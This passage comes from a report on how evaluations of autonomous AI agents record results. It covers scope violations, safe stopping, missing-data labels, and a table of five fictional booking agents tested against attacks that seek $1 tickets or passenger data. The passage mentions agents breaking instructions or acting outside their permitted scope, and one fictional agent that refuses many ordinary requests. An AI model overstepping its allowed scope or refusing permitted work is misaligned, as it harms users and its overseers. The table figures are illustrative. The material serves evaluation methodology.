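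Readers can do much of this analysis themselves if evaluators publish enough detail, but many evaluations don't record the necessary detail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 agent evaluations and found that 87 recorded whether an agent broke its instructions or had effects outside its permitted scope, 43 recorded whether it stopped safely, and only 33 recorded both in the same run.

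Some evaluators already label missing results well. Naik and colleagues mark one item in a sample rating as "unassessed" and leave its score blank. Anthropic names three models from other developers that lack computer-use results in a prompt-injection chart. Tang and colleagues print a dash for AutoGLM's safe share on 102 harder cases because AutoGLM took no relevant action in any of them.

The table below shows how evaluators could report five fictional booking agents. The capability gate is 60%, and a quarter of the agents that fail it get a security test anyway. An agent passes a security test if at most 2 of 200 attacks achieve the stated result. Agent D can't complete a sale, but it can read files and send messages, so only one of its results is undefined. Agent E refused many ordinary requests, which may explain part of its low score. The table includes the chance of a test so that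 readers can calculate the weights.

| Agent | Bookings completed | Requests refused | Chance of a security test | Attacker gets a ticket for $1 | Attacker gets passenger data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1% | 100% | Passed (0 of 200) | Passed (2 of 200) |
| B | 71% | 3% | 100% | Passed (1 of 200) | Failed (26 of 200) |
| C | 34% | 2% | 25%, drawn | Failed (9 of 200) | Failed (41 of 200) |
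| D | 0% | 1% | 25%, drawn | Undefined | Passed (1 of 200) |
| E | 41% | 24% | 25%, not drawn | Not tested | Not tested |
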